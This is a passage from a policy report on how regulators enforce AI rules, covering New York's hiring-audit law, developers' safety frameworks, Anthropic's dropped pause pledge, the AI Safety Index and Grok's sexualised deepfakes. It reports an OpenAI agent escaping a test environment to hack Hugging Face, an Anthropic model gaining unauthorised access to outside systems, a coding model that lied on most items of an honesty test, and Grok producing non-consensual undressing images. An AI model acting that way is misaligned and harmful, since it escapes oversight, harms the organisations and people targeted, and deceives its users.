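The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's telephone line by posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency. In one call, the operator told the complainant to take the matter up with the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Complaints can get lost this way, and applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them won't complain at all, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

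According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, the agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. They report that it accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to fix its handling of complaints and consult technical experts. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to fully investigate the 17 potential problems. *Null Compliance* had attributed the reliance on complaints partly to the law, which the researchers thought gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the agency has this power but rarely uses it.

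The agency has since become more aggressive. Its commissioner since January 2026, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff, has a new research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities. The early cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concern other matters, such as delivery workers' pay and illegal fees charged to job seekers. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to be on the public record, three and a half years after the law took effect.

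### Whether discrimination has fallen

Nobody appears to have measured whether the law has reduced discrimination. Published audits are hard to compare over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address, and some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Even if the published ratios clearly rose, the reason could simply be that employers with bad results had stopped publishing.

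There is slight evidence of a change in conduct. *Null Compliance* reports that one company said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still uses them elsewhere. This removes any bias in the tools from those decisions, but applicants benefit only if the recruiters who replace the tools are less biased, and nobody audits the recruiters. Researchers could learn more by sending matched fictitious applications to employers inside and outside the city and comparing how often each group gets an interview. This wouldn't require employers' cooperation, and it would measure the outcome that matters to applicants.

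### Frameworks that companies write themselves

California's SB 53 and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice both rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. A developer that signs the Code must give its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers choose how much to promise, so an inspector who confirms that a company kept its promises may learn little about whether its models are safe.

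The promises vary widely in how much they require. Assessors scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The assessors found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to check later whether it had done it.

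A company with a low score isn't necessarily careless, since it may take precautions it hasn't written down. The assessors also said that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But most companies could promise much more by copying their peers. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The law may even encourage a company to promise less. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it, the Frontier Compliance Framework. This was much thinner than the company's existing voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the new framework defines levels of risk but doesn't bind the company to particular safeguards at each level. The detailed promises in the Responsible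 Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and two months later Anthropic dropped the central one, a pledge to pause.

Gallagher, drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight, interprets the separate document as an attempt to minimise legal commitments. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic wanted to keep experimenting with ambitious policies without risking a lawsuit whenever it revised one. Either way, the company responded to SB 53's incentive to keep legally binding promises modest. Anthropic would probably do well in a compliance audit, which would test the weaker of the two documents.

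### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project has also accused three other developers of breaking their own frameworks. These cases show how hard it is to settle whether a developer has broken its framework, but not how often breaches happen, because critics chose which cases to publicise.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework requires such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended the requirement only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording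 was clear. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test whether a model can work autonomously for that long. On its reading, it would therefore be hard to tell when the safeguards become compulsory.

Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning, on 12 February. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published one, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If Google's second reply is accurate, it may have done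 the necessary testing and withheld the results, which is a much smaller failing than skipping the tests, but outsiders can't tell which happened.

The dispute over xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is easier to judge because xAI's framework set a numerical limit. In August 2025 the company said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This is a weak defence, because coding models often act with little supervision, and a dishonest one could do more damage than a dishonest chatbot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

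All three companies argued that a requirement didn't cover their model, much as most employers told the Cornell researchers that Local Law 144 didn't cover them. A regulator with the power to demand internal records could resolve some of these disputes. xAI released its model before SB 53 took effect, but the other two releases came afterward, so California's attorney general could in principle have examined them. There appears to have been no public case against either company.

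### Enforcement in the European Union

Most leading Western developers signed the EU's Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it.

The AI Office began using its new powers within weeks of receiving them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their testing and safety duties. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn things that companies would leave out of a framework.

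By 1 September, more than thirty providers had received the requests. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two lines of inquiry, one into the safety of the most advanced models and the other into copyright and transparency. The second focused on companies that had stayed away from informal talks or hadn't published a summary of their training data. Some providers may have neglected even this paperwork during the year when the Commission couldn't fine them, but older models have a later deadline, so a missing summary isn't always a breach.

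The requests on safety followed a summer in which, Euronews reported, an OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office has gone further than New York City's agency did in its first two years, because it is asking companies about their conduct and not just reading what they chose to publish.

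*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act mainly regulates models on the European market, while at least one of the hacks began in a test. The Commission wouldn't say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). But its spokesman said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

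As of early December, there is no public record of a fine or of an order to restrict a model, but four months is too short to conclude that the Commission won't impose them. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a draft procedure for fines that would give the Commission five years to act. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A fine in 2031 could still deter a company that expects it, but it would not help people harmed by a 2026 model, which the company will probably have retired long before then.

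Enforcement hasn't started for high-risk systems such as hiring software, because lawmakers postponed the duties when the technical standards ran late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver those standards by April 2025. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. New York's experience suggests that those guidelines matter a great deal, because an employer that successfully argues its software falls outside a regulated category avoids all of that category's duties.

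### Disclosure as a first step

There is a good case for starting with disclosure even when companies comply badly. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that the technology is changing too quickly for officials to write the best standards into law, so SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength. A rule written in 2024 that required particular tests would probably look outdated by now. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards but objects to leaving the job to the companies. She points to financial accounting in the United States, where an expert nonprofit, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that companies must follow.

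Published commitments also give critics something to check. Nobody could have accused xAI of breaking its limit on dishonesty if it hadn't published one. The hiring audits also revealed low impact ratios that applicants and researchers would otherwise never have seen. Preparing a disclosure can change a company's behaviour before anyone reads it. *Null Compliance* argues that Local Law 144 is most likely to help by making employers stop, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them.

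Many of the law's faults are also fairly easy to fix. Researchers who have studied it recommend covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. These changes would make a missing audit much stronger evidence of a breach and let researchers follow results from year to year, without requiring legislators to decide how much bias is acceptable.

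However, a first step helps most if stronger rules follow, and so far other states have moved in different directions. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, describe two examples. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, which goes well beyond disclosure. Connecticut borrowed from New York City's law but left out the compulsory audits, so from October 2027 employers there will only have to give notice. But Connecticut gives employers a better incentive to test their tools for bias, because courts hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether they did so. An honest audit could therefore help a Connecticut employer's defence, while in New York it may give the claimant evidence.

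## How competition has changed developers' safety commitments

The safety frameworks that California, New York and the EU now rely on began as voluntary promises. Developers can rewrite them, so successive versions show how much each company was still willing to promise as its rivals advanced. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, regardless of what its competitors were doing. By 2026 it had withdrawn that promise, and several other developers had weakened theirs or made them conditional on what rivals do.

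### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It loosely modeled the policy on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level pairs a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions they require. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example, would need Level 3 precautions, including security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal it. If a model reached a level before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

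Anthropic (2023) said in a footnote that another company's dangerous model would not justify Anthropic having one too, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". At the time, the company said it would substantially loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Governments helped spread the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had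 them for halting development.

By then Anthropic had already widened its exception. The second version of its policy, from October 2024, no longer required a rogue state or an emergency. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small, an argument close to the excuse it had rejected a year earlier. It would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

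The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. The wording changed like this:

| Version | Anthropic's words | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever precautions fall behind abilities |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | If another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
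| 3.0, February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | To the precautions Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | Even where no specific commitment requires it |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The company still promises to keep its Level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. For more dangerous models, the policy used to require security that could stop most state-backed thieves, but it now only recommends this to the industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

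Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. The promise doesn't apply if even one careless competitor has an equally capable model. Competition puts the most pressure on safety in that situation, which is also fairly likely. After the February rewrite, Anthropic added a sentence about strongly considering a pause. It covers this situation, but nobody could show that the company had broken it.

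In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict precautions and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it gains a clear lead. In theory, both arrangements could lead to the same precautions. In practice, a company has much less to explain when it declines to follow a recommendation than it would have had under the old policy, where invoking an exception required a public explanation.

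### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's official explanation was competition. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, also told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

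Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal defence of the changes, he put less weight on competition and more on flaws in the old policy. He thought the old policy had begun to distort the company's judgement about its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the precautions were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

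Karnofsky's second complaint was that the company could not meet the higher standards in time. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He thought that protecting a model from the best-resourced governments would take a pause of perhaps several years, or security so tight that it would have a similar effect. The research organisation RAND had described its strictest security level as "currently not possible". Karnofsky argues that targets motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that these targets had led staff either to gamble on long shots or to make small improvements and hope the deadline wouldn't arrive.

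Both complaints are partly about competition. A pause is so damaging to a developer mainly because its rivals would use the time to overtake it, so a rule that made every developer pause would remove much of the pressure to misjudge a model. Karnofsky's account is therefore useful evidence about how competition works inside a company. A strict promise can make the assessment of a model less honest, because the people doing it know how much a bad result would hurt the company. A strict law could have the same effect if the company did the assessing, which is a reason to have outsiders do it.

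### Whether a lone pause would help

The case for dropping the pledge depends on whether one developer's pause would reduce the total risk. In an invented example, a careful developer adds 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe and two less careful rivals add 2 points each, for a total of 5. If the careful developer stops and the rivals don't change, the total falls to 4. The pause increases the total risk only if the rivals' combined contribution rises by more than 1 point, perhaps because they race harder or can no longer learn from the careful developer's safety research.

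In Gan's race model, one developer's restraint still helps, though much less than a limit on all developers would. This makes it easier to defend the claim that a lone pause achieves little than the claim that it backfires, but nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic made the second claim cautiously, writing that a pause "could result in a world that is less safe" and that the situation had not yet arisen.

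Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky expects the opposite, because of what he calls a grey zone, in which a company can't show that a model is either safe or dangerous. Anthropic switched on its Level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused on such evidence might appear to be raising a false alarm, and he believes that some firms close behind the leaders would treat its pause as an opportunity.

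Karnofsky's argument is plausible for a pause announced without evidence. It is weaker as an argument against keeping the pledge, because the old policy already let Anthropic proceed if its rivals were reckless, provided that it admitted the danger. Karnofsky considered keeping the pledge until the company had to use that exception, but rejected the idea partly because it would show other developers that they could scrap such promises when keeping them became inconvenient. Critics think the February rewrite had that effect.

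### What the critics say

Gallagher interprets the episode as confirming a prediction that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made in July 2024. They wrote that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing firms that pay for billion-dollar training runs won't accept promises that reduce their returns. On this view, even a developer that starts out caring about safety has to behave much like one that doesn't, or it loses the money it needs to stay at the frontier. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it bound only Anthropic.

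Other critics object more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that it was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. Anthropic did give that impression in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, where it said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable feature. A commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying, in almost every conversation on the subject, that outsiders should hold the company to it.

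Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company won't follow. But they conclude, as Anthropic's critics would, that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. They also think it could have promised more on its own, such as to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals or to get board approval before releasing very capable models.

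### Conditions in other companies' frameworks

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that some precautions lose much of their value unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

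Meta's framework also depends on competitors, though less obviously. It defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model's help was no longer unique, and the threshold would move without any change to the framework's text. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed baselines for some thresholds, so a competitor's careless release doesn't make their own models look safer. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI.

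By July 2026 all four companies had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and some cited their competitors' actions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also reports that between 2024 and 2026 the same companies gradually reversed bans on military work and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Competition is one likely reason, since a company that refuses a contract can lose it to a rival, as Anthropic did in February. But politics, the prospect of government money and changed views on national defence would all have pushed in the same direction.

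### When good practices spread

Competition can also raise standards, because no developer wants to look careless beside its peers. Anthropic calls this a race to the top and says that encouraging it was one purpose of its policy. Anthropic (2026) claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. Williams and Freund count a total of eleven companies that followed Anthropic.

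Some precautions have spread between companies, as have safety documents. To meet its Level 3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic would not have made its own models so hard to misuse without something like the policy that set this standard. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the classifiers sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. A public goal gave staff a reason to finish the work. This is an insider's judgement, but it is better evidence than a count of frameworks because it concerns a change in the product rather than in a document.

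It is hard to say that competition caused responsible scaling policies to spread. METR was promoting the idea to companies before Anthropic adopted it. The British government was asking developers for such policies in the autumn of 2023, and the Seoul summit made them an international expectation. Companies could also see that legislators were becoming interested. Competition, government pressure and persuasion by a few researchers all encouraged companies to adopt these policies, and the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

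The practices that spread also seem to have been the ones that put developers at little competitive disadvantage. Publishing a framework takes very little effort. Running classifiers takes more, but Anthropic could do it without falling behind. Keeping the promise to stop would have made a developer fall behind its competitors, and companies have since qualified that promise. The exceptions spread much as the frameworks had. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their conditions within the next six months, and Anthropic then went further in 2026.

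The newest version of Anthropic's policy is meant to make copying better precautions routine. If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily a delay. Karnofsky hopes that Anthropic's risk reports will put similar pressure on other companies, because outsiders will be able to compare companies' reports. Williams and Freund welcome both ideas but fear that rivals will copy the policy's weaker promises without its extra transparency.

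### What the AI Safety Index can show

The Future of Life Institute grades companies about twice a year. For its Summer 2026 edition it collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, from testing and safety frameworks to the protection of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4 would be an A:

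| Company | Based in | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK, with a US parent | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D | F |
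| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The worst grades are in the last column, which covers companies' strategy and research for keeping extremely capable AI under control. The reviewers judged existing efforts "entirely inadequate", even those of the highest-ranked companies.

Mistral came last of the nine companies in the table, though it is the only one with its head office in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law. This is weak evidence that regulation fails to make companies safer, because the AI Act applies to every provider that sells a model in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same duties there as Mistral. The institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could fine anyone. Mistral is also much smaller than the leaders, with less money for safety teams, and its executives often play down the most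 extreme risks, according to the institute.

The four American companies sell to many of the same customers and obey the same federal and Californian laws, yet their scores run from 0.65 to 2.66. This gap suggests that outside pressure has so far been weak enough for very different companies to survive under it. It doesn't show that the difference comes from leaders' values rather than outside pressure, because the companies don't all face the same market. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which may ask harder questions about safety, while xAI has a smaller share of the business market and can draw on Elon Musk's other companies. Competition could also have lowered every score by a similar amount, and comparing companies that all face it would not reveal this.

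The index measures openness as well as safety. Only five of the nine companies returned the institute's survey, and they are the top five in the table. Taking part is one of the indicators, and the answers supplied evidence that outsiders couldn't otherwise see. A secretive company with good internal precautions would therefore probably score badly. The index also counts whether a company's leaders endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Small differences in score, such as the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, mean nothing.

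Changes over time may eventually be better evidence of the law's effect than any single table. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although neither moved to a new market or legal system. If companies improve after the Commission starts imposing fines, and improve most on the points the law covers, that would suggest the law is having an effect.

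### Calls for limits on everyone

If competition prevents a company from slowing down alone, its leaders have a reason to ask for a rule that binds their rivals too. Around the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that each could verify. It also notes that nobody offered to go first and that the proposals didn't define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

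On 28 July, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request makes sense if the obstacle to slowing down is verification, because a company that can't check whether its rivals have slowed down has little reason to believe that they have.

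In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call. Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The legislation would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but his plan would go well beyond the disclosure laws in California and New York.

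Amodei also announced that Anthropic, acting on its own, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable, though smaller-scale research continues.

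Anthropic chose to delay alone for six weeks, nine months after saying that it couldn't promise to pause alone. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that competition leaves a developer no room at all. The decision may have come from its leaders' values or from a wish to look consistent while asking for a law, and outsiders can't tell which. In either case, a delay that a company chooses is easier to cancel than one it has promised, and much easier than one the law requires.

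The six-week delay probably did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates a median postponement of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The figure comes from a model rather than a measurement, but it fits the argument that one company can't do much to slow an industry while its rivals keep working. It also doesn't account for the delay's stated purpose, which was to improve security. Six weeks of extra security work might make the next model much harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

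David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by supporting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic is among the leaders and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a government that can block training could end up protecting the companies already ahead. A slowdown agreed between competitors could also save them money at their customers' expense.

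Some details of the plan count against the charge. The wait of 60 to 90 days would be hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and the duties would apply to frontier developers, not small firms. Anthropic had also addressed part of the worry before Sacks raised it, writing in its February policy that whoever decides which developers must prove their systems safe should try to avoid burdening smaller ones unnecessarily. How much the plan favours the leaders will depend on where a law sets the threshold and on whether the officials who can block a training run are independent of the companies that asked for them to have that power. Even a rule that benefits Anthropic could be good for the public, because minimum standards can raise both safety and profits, as in Laufer and colleagues' example.

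## What changed after regulators and courts stepped in

Regulators and courts have mostly dealt with AI one product at a time. In January 2026, Elon Musk's xAI restricted its chatbot Grok while officials in several countries were investigating it. Character.AI and OpenAI added protections for teenagers after bereaved parents sued them, and in June a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks. All four companies changed their products soon after the pressure began, something audits of documents have not been able to show. It is much harder to establish why they did so and whether anyone was safer as a result.

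### Grok's sexualised images

xAI and the social network X belong to the same company, and Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to somebody else's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result in public. During December 2025 a growing number of users asked it to undress people, mostly women who hadn't agreed to it, and some of the images showed children. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. At that rate it would have made about 160,000 a day.

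*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, has the most useful measurements. Between 25 December and 1 January, AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for an image and 20,000 images that Grok had posted. It didn't filter them by content, so they should fairly represent the account's public output that week. In 53% of the images, people were in "minimal attire", and most of these people were women. In a sample from 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

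Governments acted between the two samples:

| Date | Official action | Measurements and changes to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | – | 53% of sampled images show people in minimal attire |
| 2 January | France opens an investigation | – |
| 5 January | – | AI Forensics publishes its first findings |
| 8 January | The European Commission tells X to keep its records on Grok until the end of 2026 | – |
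| 9 January | – | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | – |
| 13 and 14 January | California opens an investigation (14 January) | Under 10% of sampled images show people in minimal attire |
| Late on 14 January | – | xAI announces limits on editing images of real people |

California's investigation and xAI's announcement came too late to explain much of the fall, because AI Forensics was already taking its second sample by then. Either X had been adding safeguards before it announced them, or different people were asking for images.

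X had certainly changed who could request images. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If these paying users had always requested fewer images of this kind, the share of such images would have fallen even without a new safeguard. But for this to explain the whole fall, such images must have made up under 10% of verified users' images and over 65% of everyone else's before 9 January, when the overall share was 53%. A gap that large is possible but unlikely, so X had probably also made Grok refuse more requests.

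The percentages may understate the improvement on X. Suppose Grok had been making 100 images an hour, 53 of them showing people in minimal attire. If only verified users remained and they requested images as often as before, Grok would make 22 images an hour, and the number showing people in minimal attire would fall by about 96%, from 53 to about two.

However, both samples cover only what Grok posted on X. xAI also offers Grok through a separate app and website, where AI Forensics and the magazine *Wired* found that it made much more explicit images and videos. AI Forensics was still finding sexualised images of people there on 20 January. Some users may have moved from X to the app, which would have done little to help victims. The public measurements therefore can't show how much total harm fell, though images on X were probably the most damaging for each person pictured, since strangers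 and acquaintances could see them at once.

### Publicity or regulation

The effect of the investigations can't be separated from that of the publicity, because X faced the threat of fines and public anger at the same time. Two French lawmakers raised the matter before the investigation in France began, and Ofcom acted after press reports. AI Forensics published its findings and also passed examples to the French authorities. Each investigation then produced more headlines.

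Some evidence suggests that the law itself mattered. xAI said it was blocking images of people in skimpy clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over*. A company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to limit the block to those places, because a picture made in a country without such a law is just as embarrassing. A change in Musk's values also seems unlikely to explain the block, since he laughed off the trend at first. Researchers could test the law's effect by sending the same harmless requests, with the consent of the people pictured, from countries with and without a ban.

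A company can respond to pressure in a way that suits it, as X did when it kept letting paid subscribers make these images for several days. Restricting access to subscribers would have reduced the number of images and made their creators easier to trace, but it also gave X a financial interest in demand for the images.

### What became of the investigations

Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok within about three weeks, after X promised further safeguards. The other cases have moved much more slowly. In October Ofcom was still deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography on X. X then changed its age checks, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints.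 The News International also cites a Reuters test in which Grok, despite the January restrictions, still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented.

California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days after opening his investigation. In March, *Le Monde* reported that prosecutors in the French case suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If they are right, bad publicity was attractive to the company for a time, and the usual assumption that a scandal punishes a careless developer is wrong in this case.

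The European Commission's investigation remains open. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires X to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. As with New York's hiring law, a company that could decide what its own assessment covered left out the most important part. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which commits it to identifying risks of this kind.

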